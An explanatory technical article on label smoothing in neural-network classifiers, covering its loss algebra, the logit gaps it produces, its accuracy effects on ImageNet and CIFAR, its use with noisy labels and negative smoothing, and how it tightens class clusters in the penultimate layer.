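# Label smoothing: its effects on representations, confidence, calibration and adversarial robustness

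## What is label smoothing and what does it ask a network to do?

Label smoothing is a method of training neural-network classifiers on slightly softened labels. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the kind of object in a photograph or the next word in a sentence. Training labels normally give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. Label smoothing changes only these labels. It takes a small share of the probability, commonly a tenth, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the correct one.

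Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues proposed label smoothing for an image classifier in Google's Inception family. Their paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, came out in December 2015 and appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2016. Leading systems for image recognition, translation and speech recognition soon used the method, but Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), still described it as poorly understood. Most of what they and others later found can be traced to a few lines of algebra about the scores a network gives its classes.

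### From features to probabilities

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer, and its activations, a list of numbers h, are the features from which the network makes its decision. The output layer holds a list of weights w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and computes a score for the class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax function then turns the K logits into K probabilities that add up to 1:

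p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class with a confidence of 67%, where confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and the prediction p:

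H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k

The loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Usually q is a hard target, which gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Only the correct class's term is then nonzero, so the loss is −ln p_correct.

### Why hard targets drive logits apart

Softmax gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 only if its logit is infinitely far above the rest, so no finite set of logits minimizes the loss. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that training therefore keeps pushing the correct logit further above the others. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability minus the target. For the correct class this is p_correct − 1, which is always negative, so gradient descent keeps raising that logit. For each wrong class it is p_k, which is always positive, so gradient descent keeps lowering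 that logit. The slopes get closer to zero as the prediction improves.

A network that already classifies its whole training set correctly can lower the loss further by multiplying all its logits by a number above 1. If the first class is correct, doubling the three logits in the example raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 nats, without changing the prediction. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) observed this in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Once training accuracy had reached 100%, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits.

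How large the logits grow in practice depends on how the network is trained. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the hard-target loss as ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the lead of the correct logit over all the wrong logits combined. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, after correcting a rounding error that makes standard 32-bit code compute the loss as exactly zero once m passes about 16.6. The margin kept growing without weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, but with it the margin levelled off near 18.4, where the wrong classes together have about one hundred-millionth of the probability.

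The figure of 18.4 is ln(1/ε) for ε = 10⁻⁸, a constant that the Adam optimiser adds to a denominator in its update rule. It does not depend on how reliable the labels are or how hard the examples are. These are toy problems that a network can memorise completely, and a large image classifier may reach much smaller margins, though the loss puts no upper limit on them.

Szegedy and colleagues saw two dangers in this, both of which they attributed to excessive confidence. A model that learns to assign full probability to every training label may not generalise. Large logit gaps also make a model slow to adapt, because the slope of the loss with respect to any logit is never larger than 1 in size. From here on, overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. It matters when people act on a model's confidence. For example, a clinic that lets software clear every scan it rates 99%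 likely to be free of disease will miss disease if such ratings are right only 90% of the time.

### The smoothed target

Label smoothing replaces the hard target with a mixture. For a smoothing factor α and K classes,

smoothed target = (1 − α) × hard target + α/K for each class

The correct class therefore has a target of 1 − α + α/K, and each wrong class has a target of α/K. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the image dataset that Szegedy and colleagues used, they are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

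The smoothed target can also be understood in terms of label noise. If the true label is kept with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaced with a class drawn at random, which may be the true one, the smoothed target is the average over many such draws. Training on it therefore has the effect of random relabelling without giving the network any wrong labels. Szegedy and colleagues allowed the replacement to be drawn from any fixed distribution over the classes, but used the uniform one in their experiments.

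Later work often kept their α of 0.1. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tried values from 0.05 upwards and chose 0.1 for digit recognition, small colour images, language modelling and translation. On TIMIT, a small speech data set, 0.2 worked better.

Some papers and programs use a slightly different rule, which assigns 1 − α to the correct class and α/(K − 1) to each wrong class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.90 and 0.011 instead of 0.91 and 0.01. With many classes, the two rules give nearly the same targets.

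### The gap that minimises the loss

Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the prediction equals the target. Under softmax the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the best gap between the correct logit and each wrong one follows at once:

gap = ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1, the gap is ln 91 ≈ 4.51 when K = 10 and ln 9,001 ≈ 9.1 when K = 1,000. A smaller α widens the gap. As α approaches 0, the targets become hard and the gap goes to infinity.

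The loss at this best point is above zero because the target spreads probability across all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss is −0.91 ln 0.91 − 0.09 ln 0.01 = 0.50 nats; with 1,000 classes and the same α, it is 1.01 nats. A training loss of 0.50 can therefore mean a perfect fit in the ten-class case, and losses from smoothed and unsmoothed training are not directly comparable.

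The table follows a ten-class prediction as the correct logit pulls away from nine equal wrong ones, with α = 0.1.

| Gap between logits | Probability of correct class | Loss, hard target (nats) | Loss, smoothed target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.51 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

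With the hard target, the loss falls with each row of the table, but with the smoothed target it starts rising after 4.51, and a near-certain correct answer has almost as high a loss as one predicted with 45% confidence. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) adds that the smoothed loss stays curved at its minimum, whereas the curvature of the hard-target loss fades to zero as predictions approach certainty.

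Smoothing also affects how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. With a hard target, the loss depends only on their total probability. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, use Jensen's inequality to show that, for any given total, the smoothed loss is lowest when the wrong classes share it equally. However, an equal split can be undesirable. In Pereyra and colleagues' example of a photograph of a BMW, a network that gives "Audi" a probability of 10⁻³ and "carrot" 10⁻⁹ is better than one with the two numbers swapped, since the small probabilities reflect how the network generalises. The smoothed target sets both classes to α/K, which discourages the network from learning this difference.

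Weight decay shrinks the gap further. Guo and colleagues solved for the exact optimum in a simplified network whose features are free variables, one set for each training example. The gap there is ln(K/(α + c) − K + 1), where c rises with the strength of the weight decay. This reduces to the formula above when c is 0. Without smoothing (α = 0), only weight decay keeps the gap finite. The gap depends on α and c only through their sum, so weight decay in this model has the same effect on the gap as a little extra smoothing.

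Trained networks come close to the predicted value. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two ResNet-50-D image classifiers, one trained with smoothing at α = 0.1 and one without, on held-out ImageNet images. For each image, the paper measured the gap between the largest logit, whether or not it belonged to the correct class, and the average of the others. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical 9.1 (the paper uses the α/(K − 1) rule, which makes no visible difference at this size) and had fewer extreme values than without it.

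The logits centre on that value but spread around it, because a network usually cannot place every example exactly at the optimum. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse this compromise for linear classifiers, which compute logits directly from fixed features. Training without smoothing pushes the logits towards infinity, whereas training with smoothing gathers them as tightly as the data allow around a finite target. Their analysis covers any convex penalty on the logits, including label smoothing, but their numerical experiments used a simpler squared penalty instead.

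The target of 0.91 depends only on α and K, not on how often the network is right, so smoothing may lower confidence by too much or too little. The usual way to check is to measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

### A pull towards the uniform distribution

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts. Write q for the hard target, q′ for the smoothed one and u for the uniform distribution, which gives each class 1/K. Szegedy and colleagues obtain

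H(q′, p) = (1 − α) H(q, p) + α H(u, p)

and the last term is a divergence plus a constant: H(u, p) = KL(u‖p) + ln K. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(u‖p) is the average of ln(u_k/p_k) over the classes, with weights taken from u. It is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction moves away. Training with label smoothing is therefore training with (1 − α) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus α times a divergence from the uniform distribution. At α = 0.1 the divergence has a ninth of the weight of the cross-entropy.

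Szegedy and colleagues mentioned another way to measure distance from uniformity, the negative entropy of the prediction, and said they had not tried it. Pereyra and colleagues did, and called it the confidence penalty. Their loss is

H(q, p) − β H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, and β sets the strength. As *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) works out, the negative entropy equals KL(p‖u) up to a constant. The confidence penalty thus uses the same divergence as label smoothing with its two arguments swapped. (Pereyra and colleagues print a minus sign in front of KL(u‖p) in their formula for label smoothing. It should be a plus, or the loss would reward confident predictions.)

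Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes how much weight each class gets. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) describes the divergence in label smoothing, KL(u‖p), as an average over the uniform distribution u, so every class has equal weight however implausible it is. The confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u), which is weighted by the model's own probabilities p, so a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing. If a prediction splits its probability evenly over five of ten classes and gives the other five zero, KL(p‖u) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(u‖p) is infinite. For ten classes, KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln 10 = 2.30 nats, whereas KL(u‖p) has no upper bound.

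Both methods still keep the logits from growing without limit. For the confidence penalty, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an optimal gap of 1/(β × p_correct) between the correct class's logit and each of the others. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, the gap is about 10 and the correct class has a probability of 0.9996. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 would give a probability of 0.91, so α and β are not interchangeable. Pereyra and colleagues found that the best β ranged from 0.1 for small colour images to 2.5 for translation.

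### The extra term in logits

A different arrangement of the same loss leaves the ordinary cross-entropy whole and collects everything that smoothing adds into one term. Since ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ_j e^(z_j), the two cross-entropies are

H(q, p) = ln Σ_j e^(z_j) − z_correct

H(u, p) = ln Σ_j e^(z_j) − mean z

where mean z is the average of all K logits. Smoothing adds α[H(u, p) − H(q, p)] to the hard-target loss. The logarithms cancel, which leaves

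smoothed loss = H(q, p) + α(z_correct − mean z)

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) derived a version of this for any smoothing distribution. In *MaxSup* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues state it in the form above and base their analysis of label smoothing on it.

The added term is linear in the logits, so its gradient is the same at every level of confidence. It pushes the correct logit down with strength α(1 − 1/K) and each wrong logit up with strength α/K, which are 0.09 and 0.01 for ten classes and α = 0.1. The ordinary cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up with strength 1 − p_correct, which shrinks as confidence grows. In this example, the two pushes on the correct logit balance when 1 − p_correct = 0.09, so p_correct is 0.91, which equals the smoothed target.

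The term acts on the logit of the labelled class, whichever class the network predicts. When the network misclassifies an example, the term holds down a logit that is already too low. To isolate this effect, Zhou and colleagues split the term into one part for logits below the correct one and another for logits above it.

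## Does it make image classifiers more accurate?

Label smoothing usually makes an image classifier slightly more accurate. For convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, most of the gains measured on ImageNet are between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a gain of half a point means about 250 more images classified correctly. Some networks gain more and some gain nothing, and the effect on accuracy is different when many of the training labels are wrong.

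### Gains on ImageNet

Szegedy and colleagues reported that label smoothing consistently lowered both top-1 and top-5 error by about 0.2 percentage points. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring. In a survey of earlier results, Müller and colleagues list the top-1 error of Inception-v2 as 23.1% without smoothing and 22.8% with it. These figures are reported without their spread over repeated runs, and changing only a network's random starting weights can easily shift its error by a tenth of a point or more.

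Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* Average top-1 accuracy rose from 77.0% with hard targets to 77.6% with smoothing. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points for every loss they tried, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. They tuned α between 0.08 and 0.12 on held-out training images and chose the stopping point separately for each loss, at 146 epochs (passes through the training data) for hard targets and 180 for smoothing. Both sets of networks reached 93.6% accuracy on the training images, so the gain comes from better generalisation. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, from 65.0% to 65.7%. With Inception-v3, however, the gain was only 0.2 points, from 78.6% to 78.8%.

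A 2025 comparison by Zhou and colleagues covers more networks. The table gives the networks' top-1 accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes.

| Network | ImageNet, hard targets | ImageNet, smoothed | CIFAR-100, hard targets | CIFAR-100, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09 ± 0.12 | 69.54 ± 0.15 | 76.16 ± 0.18 | 77.05 ± 0.17 |
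| ResNet-50 | 76.41 ± 0.10 | 76.91 ± 0.11 | 78.69 ± 0.16 | 78.88 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96 ± 0.18 | 77.37 ± 0.15 | 79.11 ± 0.21 | 79.19 ± 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40 ± 0.12 | 71.61 ± 0.09 | 68.06 ± 0.06 | 69.65 ± 0.08 |
| DeiT-Small | 74.39 ± 0.19 | 76.08 ± 0.16 | – | – |

The 1.4-point gain for ResNet-101 on ImageNet may be partly due to a poorly trained baseline. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50 and would normally be more accurate, as it is in the other three columns, but with hard targets on ImageNet it is less accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained all their ResNets for 200 epochs with the same settings. If the hard-target ResNet-101 reached its best accuracy earlier, stopping its training at that point might have removed part of the gap.

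DeiT-Small gained the most, at 1.7 points. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It is usually trained with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Zhou and colleagues turned both off to keep the training objective unchanged. Because both methods also soften the labels, the gain from label smoothing may be smaller when they are on.

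A separate set of runs with the same network, DeiT-Small, shows which part of the smoothing term raises accuracy. Hard targets gave 74.21% and ordinary smoothing gave 75.91%. Keeping only the part that acts on logits below the correct one gave 75.98%, while keeping only the part that acts on logits above it gave 73.63%, which is worse than no smoothing. The gain therefore comes from the first part. But removing the second part from ordinary smoothing added only 0.07 points, less than the usual difference between two runs.

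### Where there is no gain

Müller and colleagues found no gain in accuracy for two of the three networks whose features they examined. AlexNet scored 86.8 ± 0.2% on CIFAR-10 with hard targets and 86.7 ± 0.3% with α = 0.1. Inception-v4 scored 80.9% on ImageNet either way. The third network, a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, improved from 72.1 ± 0.3% to 72.7 ± 0.3% with label smoothing.

The effect can differ between networks trained on the same dataset. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues raised α step by step. The accuracy of a ResNet-56 improved up to α = 0.6, while that of AlexNet fell slightly. Network size does not reliably predict the gain. In the table above, the two larger ResNets gained almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and the two smallest networks gained 0.9 and 1.6 points, but on ImageNet MobileNetV2 gained least. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*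 (2025) also reports no significant gain from smoothing on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with handwritten digits that the network had to ignore.

### Why similar methods do not add up

Label smoothing is one of several changes to the loss or the output layer that raise accuracy by about the same amount. Kornblith and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off a random share of the features during training, and a logit penalty, which adds the sum of the squared logits to the loss. They measured accuracy on images held out from the training set, which are somewhat easier than the official validation images. Accuracy was 79.9% with hard targets alone, 80.4% with smoothing, and 80.4% to 80.5% with the logit penalty, depending on its strength. Combining smoothing with either of the other methods did not improve on smoothing alone. Accuracy was 80.2% to 80.3% with the logit penalty added and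 at most 80.4% with dropout added.

Kornblith and colleagues conclude that these methods work through similar mechanisms. Like label smoothing, the logit penalty and dropout limit the size of the logits. The logit penalty does this by penalizing large values, and dropout by discouraging the network from relying on a few features. Once one of these methods is in use, adding a second has little further effect. All of them also increase class separation in the penultimate layer.

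Better data augmentation, which alters the training images, does add to the gain. AutoAugment, a set of learned image distortions, raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% with the ordinary loss and from 77.9% to 78.5% with sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

Mixup is a less clear case because it changes the labels as well as the images. With ordinary augmentation, the logit penalty was 0.7 points better than the plain loss, but with Mixup both reached 78.0%. Sigmoid cross-entropy's advantage over the plain loss shrank from 0.9 to 0.5 points. Kornblith and colleagues did not run this test with label smoothing, but if it behaves like these two losses, it would improve accuracy less when combined with Mixup.

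### Smoothing in the recipes of 2026

Recent vision transformers often combine label smoothing with Mixup and CutMix. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) and *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) each trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing at α = 0.1. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) also uses all three and describes its recipe as the standard DeiT-style setup.

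Mixup and label smoothing only partly overlap. If Mixup blends images of a dog and a cat in the ratio 60 to 40, the targets are 0.6 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0 for the other 998 ImageNet classes. The loss therefore keeps falling as the network pushes those 998 logits down. Smoothing with α = 0.1 changes the targets to about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.0001, and because the 998 targets are no longer zero, the loss rises if their logits fall too far.

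It is hard to tell how much accuracy label smoothing adds, because recent experiments tend to change it together with other methods. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of how an optimiser interacts with the training recipe, turns Mixup, CutMix and smoothing on or off together. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compares protocols that differ in all of image distortions, CutMix and smoothing. The continued use of α = 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that smoothing still helps.

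Label smoothing does not apply when a network learns from another network's output probabilities instead of from labels. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) omits it from its ImageNet fine-tuning for this reason.

### When some training labels are wrong

Large datasets contain mislabelled examples, and a deep network can memorise them. It is not obvious that smoothing should help, because it has the same average effect as random relabelling and so seems to add noise to labels that are already noisy. Backward correction, an established remedy, uses the known error rate to subtract a uniform share from the loss, whereas smoothing adds one.

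Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Smoothing raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 57.1 ± 0.4% to 60.7 ± 0.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4 ± 0.6% to 84.0 ± 0.2% on CIFAR-10, several times the gains usually seen with clean labels. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 70.86% to 71.55% at α = 0.2 but fell below the baseline at α = 0.6.

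To see where the gain came from, Lukasik and colleagues checked the CIFAR-100 network's predictions on its mislabelled training images. With hard targets, it predicted the true class for 40% of them and repeated the wrong label for 18%. With α = 0.2, the figures were 53% and 8%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. So smoothing made the network memorise fewer wrong labels, and it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images from what it had learned on other images.

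Their explanation is that smoothing acts like a penalty on large weights. To fit a mislabelled cat, a network has to override the features that cat shares with correctly labelled ones, which tends to require large weights. In their example of two clusters of points separated by a straight boundary, mislabelling 5% of one cluster moves the boundary towards that cluster, and either smoothing or an ordinary weight penalty moves it back. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, the term smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all weights are zero. The explanation is only partial, because the proof does not extend to deep networks and because shrinking all the logits by the same factor would leave every prediction unchanged.

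When the error rate is known, forward correction handles noisy labels better than smoothing does. During training, it applies the known pattern of labelling errors to the network's predictions before comparing them with the labels. With the same noisy ImageNet labels, it reached 73.35% accuracy, against 71.55% for the best smoothing factor.

### Negative smoothing

The best α depends on how noisy the labels are. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derived an optimal value for noisy labels but left open whether smoothing helps at all with clean ones. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the best α can be negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, the usual formula gives targets of 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which still add up to 1 but are no longer probabilities. The network's predictions are still ordinary probabilities, and the negative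 targets make the loss fall as the predicted probabilities of the other classes get smaller.

The reasoning starts from the fact that noisy labels are already smoothed on average. Suppose each label changes to one of the other K − 1 classes with probability ε. Over many similar images, the average target is the same as the one produced by smoothing with a factor of

ν = Kε/(K − 1)

Smoothing these labels again with factor α gives a total factor of 1 − (1 − α)(1 − ν). If α* is the factor that works best on clean labels, the total equals α* when

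α = (α* − ν)/(1 − ν)

The formula gives a negative α whenever ν is larger than α*. With ten classes and α* = 0.1, this happens when the error rate is above 9%. At 20%, α ≈ −0.16, and at 60%, α ≈ −1.7. In this account, negative smoothing undoes the excess smoothing caused by the noise.

On Waveform, a small two-class dataset with 10% of its labels flipped, the predicted value of −0.25 gave the best accuracy of the factors Wei and colleagues compared. The formula was less accurate for deep networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, average accuracy was 85.1% with hard targets (α = 0) and 88.9% with large factors of either sign (α = 0.8 and α = −6). The formula assumes unlimited data, in which errors average out, whereas a deep network can memorise individual labels. That may be why positive smoothing still helped Lukasik and colleagues at a noise level where the formula gives a negative factor.

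The broader prediction, that negative smoothing does comparatively better as noise increases, does hold. The table shows the best test accuracy, in per cent, that a ResNet-34 reached on CIFAR-10. The last column is for early-learning regularisation, which is designed to stop networks from memorising wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Negative smoothing | Early-learning regularisation |
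|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.45 | 90.24 | 89.05 | 92.57 |
| 40% | 82.72 | 83.78 | 84.85 | 91.32 |
| 60% | 74.04 | 75.01 | 77.82 | 88.86 |

At high noise levels, the specialised method is far ahead of both forms of smoothing.

Negative smoothing is also harder to train with. The loss on a single example has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the probability of a wrong class approaches zero. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the ordinary loss and switching to negative smoothing later. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first, so the switch strengthens patterns that are mostly right.

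They describe the resulting models as confident when right and unconfident when wrong, but their measure does not support the second claim. It is the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes. A low value on a misclassified image means the true class received almost no probability, which is what happens when a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

The sign of α often matters less when the labelling errors were made by people. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs, the best positive factor gave 73.44% accuracy and the best negative one 74.24%. On three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, negative smoothing was more accurate by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The difference was larger on human-labelled CIFAR-100, where positive smoothing gave 55.84% and negative smoothing 58.59%.

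## How does it change the way a network represents classes?

Label smoothing gathers the features of each class into a tighter cluster and makes the distances between clusters more equal. It also restricts where an example's features h can lie, because the smoothed loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every wrong logit by the same set amount.

### Logits as distances

Müller and colleagues treat the weights w_k of each class as a template, a point in the same space as the features. The squared distance between an example and a template is

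‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

Here h·w_k is the logit, if the bias counts as one more weight on a feature that always equals 1. The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, and ‖w_k‖² usually differs little between classes. A high logit therefore means that the example lies close to the class's template. If all templates have the same length,

‖h − w_wrong‖² − ‖h − w_correct‖² = 2 × (z_correct − z_wrong)

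With ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds every wrong class's logit by 4.51. The squared distance to each wrong template should then exceed the squared distance to the correct one by 9.02. A photograph of a cat should therefore be equally far from the "dog" and "lorry" templates. Hard targets don't require this, so the photograph can stay closer to "dog".

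The loss restricts only these differences in distance. If the features move at right angles to all the templates, the logits don't change. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the features can vary in more than a thousand directions without directly affecting the smoothed loss.

### Projecting features onto a plane

Nobody can plot 2,048 dimensions, so Müller and colleagues devised a projection that shows three classes at a time:

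1. Choose three classes.
2. Find the plane that passes through their three templates, and two perpendicular unit vectors that span it.
3. Take the features of examples from the three classes and keep only their coordinates along those two vectors.

If one of the vectors points from template 1 to template 2, an example's coordinate along it is (z_2 − z_1)/‖w_2 − w_1‖. The plot therefore shows the differences between three logits. Tight clusters of training images follow almost directly from the smoothed loss, so the plots are more informative about new images and about classes that the network confuses.

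Müller and colleagues plotted an AlexNet's representations of airplanes, automobiles and birds from CIFAR-10. The three classes formed distinct but broad clusters when the network was trained with hard targets. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but it did not make the network more accurate.

A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern for beavers, dolphins and otters. Smoothing also made the coordinates much smaller, because it limits the gaps between logits. One class formed a very tight cluster on the training images but spread towards the centre of the triangle on the validation images. The three logits are equal at the centre, so the network's confidence still varied across images it had not seen.

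The ImageNet experiment used an Inception-v4 and began with three unrelated classes: tench (a fish), meerkat and cleaver. The result was again a triangle. The next test combined tench with toy poodle and miniature poodle, two breeds that the network struggles to tell apart even on its training images. With hard targets, the two breeds formed round clusters next to each other, and the poodles and the tench blended continuously into one another. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc.

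Müller and colleagues explain the arc by saying that smoothing requires every poodle to be equally far from the tench template. The formula for the best gap gives a similar answer. For an image that is clearly a toy poodle, the toy poodle logit should be 9.1 above the tench logit, and the miniature poodle logit should be equal to the tench logit. For an image equally likely to be either breed, the best prediction is about 0.45 for each breed and 0.0001 for tench, which puts both poodle logits 8.4 above the tench logit. At the midpoint of a straight line between the two breeds, both would be only 4.55 above it. The uncertain poodles therefore lie further from the tench than a straight line would put them, and the images between the two breeds follow a curve.

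Label smoothing removed most of the information about how much a particular image of a poodle resembles a tench. That information matters when a second network learns from the first.

*Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports the same effect on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. It compares the distances between class centres, which do not depend on the choice of a plane. Smoothing made the clusters compact and spaced their centres equally far apart. With hard targets, the clusters were more dispersed, but some pairs of classes stayed closer than others.

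The templates cannot all be equally far apart when there are too many classes, because d dimensions allow at most d + 1 equidistant points. The translation model that Müller and colleagues examined has 512 features and chooses among about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at most 513 of its templates could be equidistant. Their plots for English-to-German translation still showed a tendency towards tight clusters. The plots contained errors even for the training data, because the model predicted only about 80% of those tokens correctly. Some tokens are also far more common than others, unlike the classes in the image datasets.

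### Measuring class separation

A plot of three classes leaves out most of the features and most of the classes. Kornblith and colleagues measured all of them with a single number, class separation:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. It is 0 if the features point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. d_within is the average distance between images of the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs of images. An R² of 0 means that images of the same class are, on average, as far apart as images in general, and an R² of 1 means that the features of all images in a class point in the same direction.

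The table gives their averages over eight ResNet-50 networks per loss. They measured R² on ImageNet's training images and accuracy on its validation images.

| Loss | Top-1 accuracy (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 77.0 | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 |
| Extra weight decay on the output layer | 77.7 | 0.572 |
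| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 |

Logit normalisation rescales the logits to a fixed length, cosine softmax uses only the angles between features and weights, and squared error fits each logit to a fixed number. Of all these alternatives to plain hard-target training, label smoothing increased class separation the least. With hard targets alone, R² peaked early in training and then fell, whereas with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising.

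Label smoothing seems to change how the final layers arrange the representations of images, while leaving earlier processing largely as it was. Kornblith and colleagues compared 18 networks, two trained with each loss, using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether the same pairs of images have similar representations in two layers. Most layers were very similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network, from about the thirteenth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. The share of features that are exactly zero was also similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages, but differed widely in the last.

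### When tighter clusters mean better separated classes

R² is a ratio, so it can rise because classes move apart or because each class shrinks. Zhou, Li and colleagues report both R² and the within-class distance for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The overall distance in the table is calculated from those two numbers.

| Images | Targets | Within-class distance | Overall distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
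| Training | Hard | 0.311 | 0.52 | 0.403 |
| Training | Smoothed | 0.263 | 0.50 | 0.469 |
| Validation | Hard | 0.331 | 0.60 | 0.445 |
| Validation | Smoothed | 0.254 | 0.47 | 0.461 |

With 1,000 classes, almost every pair of images comes from two different classes, so the overall distance is nearly the same as the average distance between classes. Smoothing reduced this distance, so the classes moved closer together in angle, and R² rose only because each class shrank even more. On the training images, the within-class distance fell by 15% and the overall distance by 5%, so the classes became better separated relative to their size. On the validation images, the two distances fell by 23% and 21%, and R² barely changed. There, smoothing mostly reduced the variety within classes. R² can also rise without the classes moving closer together. With MaxSup, the modified penalty that Zhou, Li and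 colleagues propose, R² on the training images was 0.519 and the overall distance rose to 0.61.

In a stricter sense, classes are separable only if a flat boundary can divide them without error. Tight clusters do not guarantee this. In Müller and colleagues' plots, the two poodle breeds were hard to separate on the training images both with and without label smoothing.

A higher R² also does not reliably mean higher accuracy on new images. Squared error has by far the highest R² in the earlier table, but it is not significantly more accurate than hard targets. Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature of the cosine softmax, which is the number it divides the cosines by. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.03 increased R² from 0.236 to 0.475 and accuracy from 74.9% to 77.5%. Raising it further to 0.08 increased R² to 0.770, but accuracy stayed at 77.5% to 77.6%. Better data augmentation,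 by contrast, improved accuracy with little change in R².

Tighter clusters helped in one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the output layers of their trained networks and fitted new ones to 40,000 ImageNet validation images, about 40 per class. On the remaining images, features from hard-target training gave the lowest accuracy, and features with greater class separation gave substantially higher accuracy. When images of a class have similar features, a few of them are enough to locate the class. This advantage applies to the classes the network was trained on. They describe such features as "overfit" to the training classes, though not to the training images.

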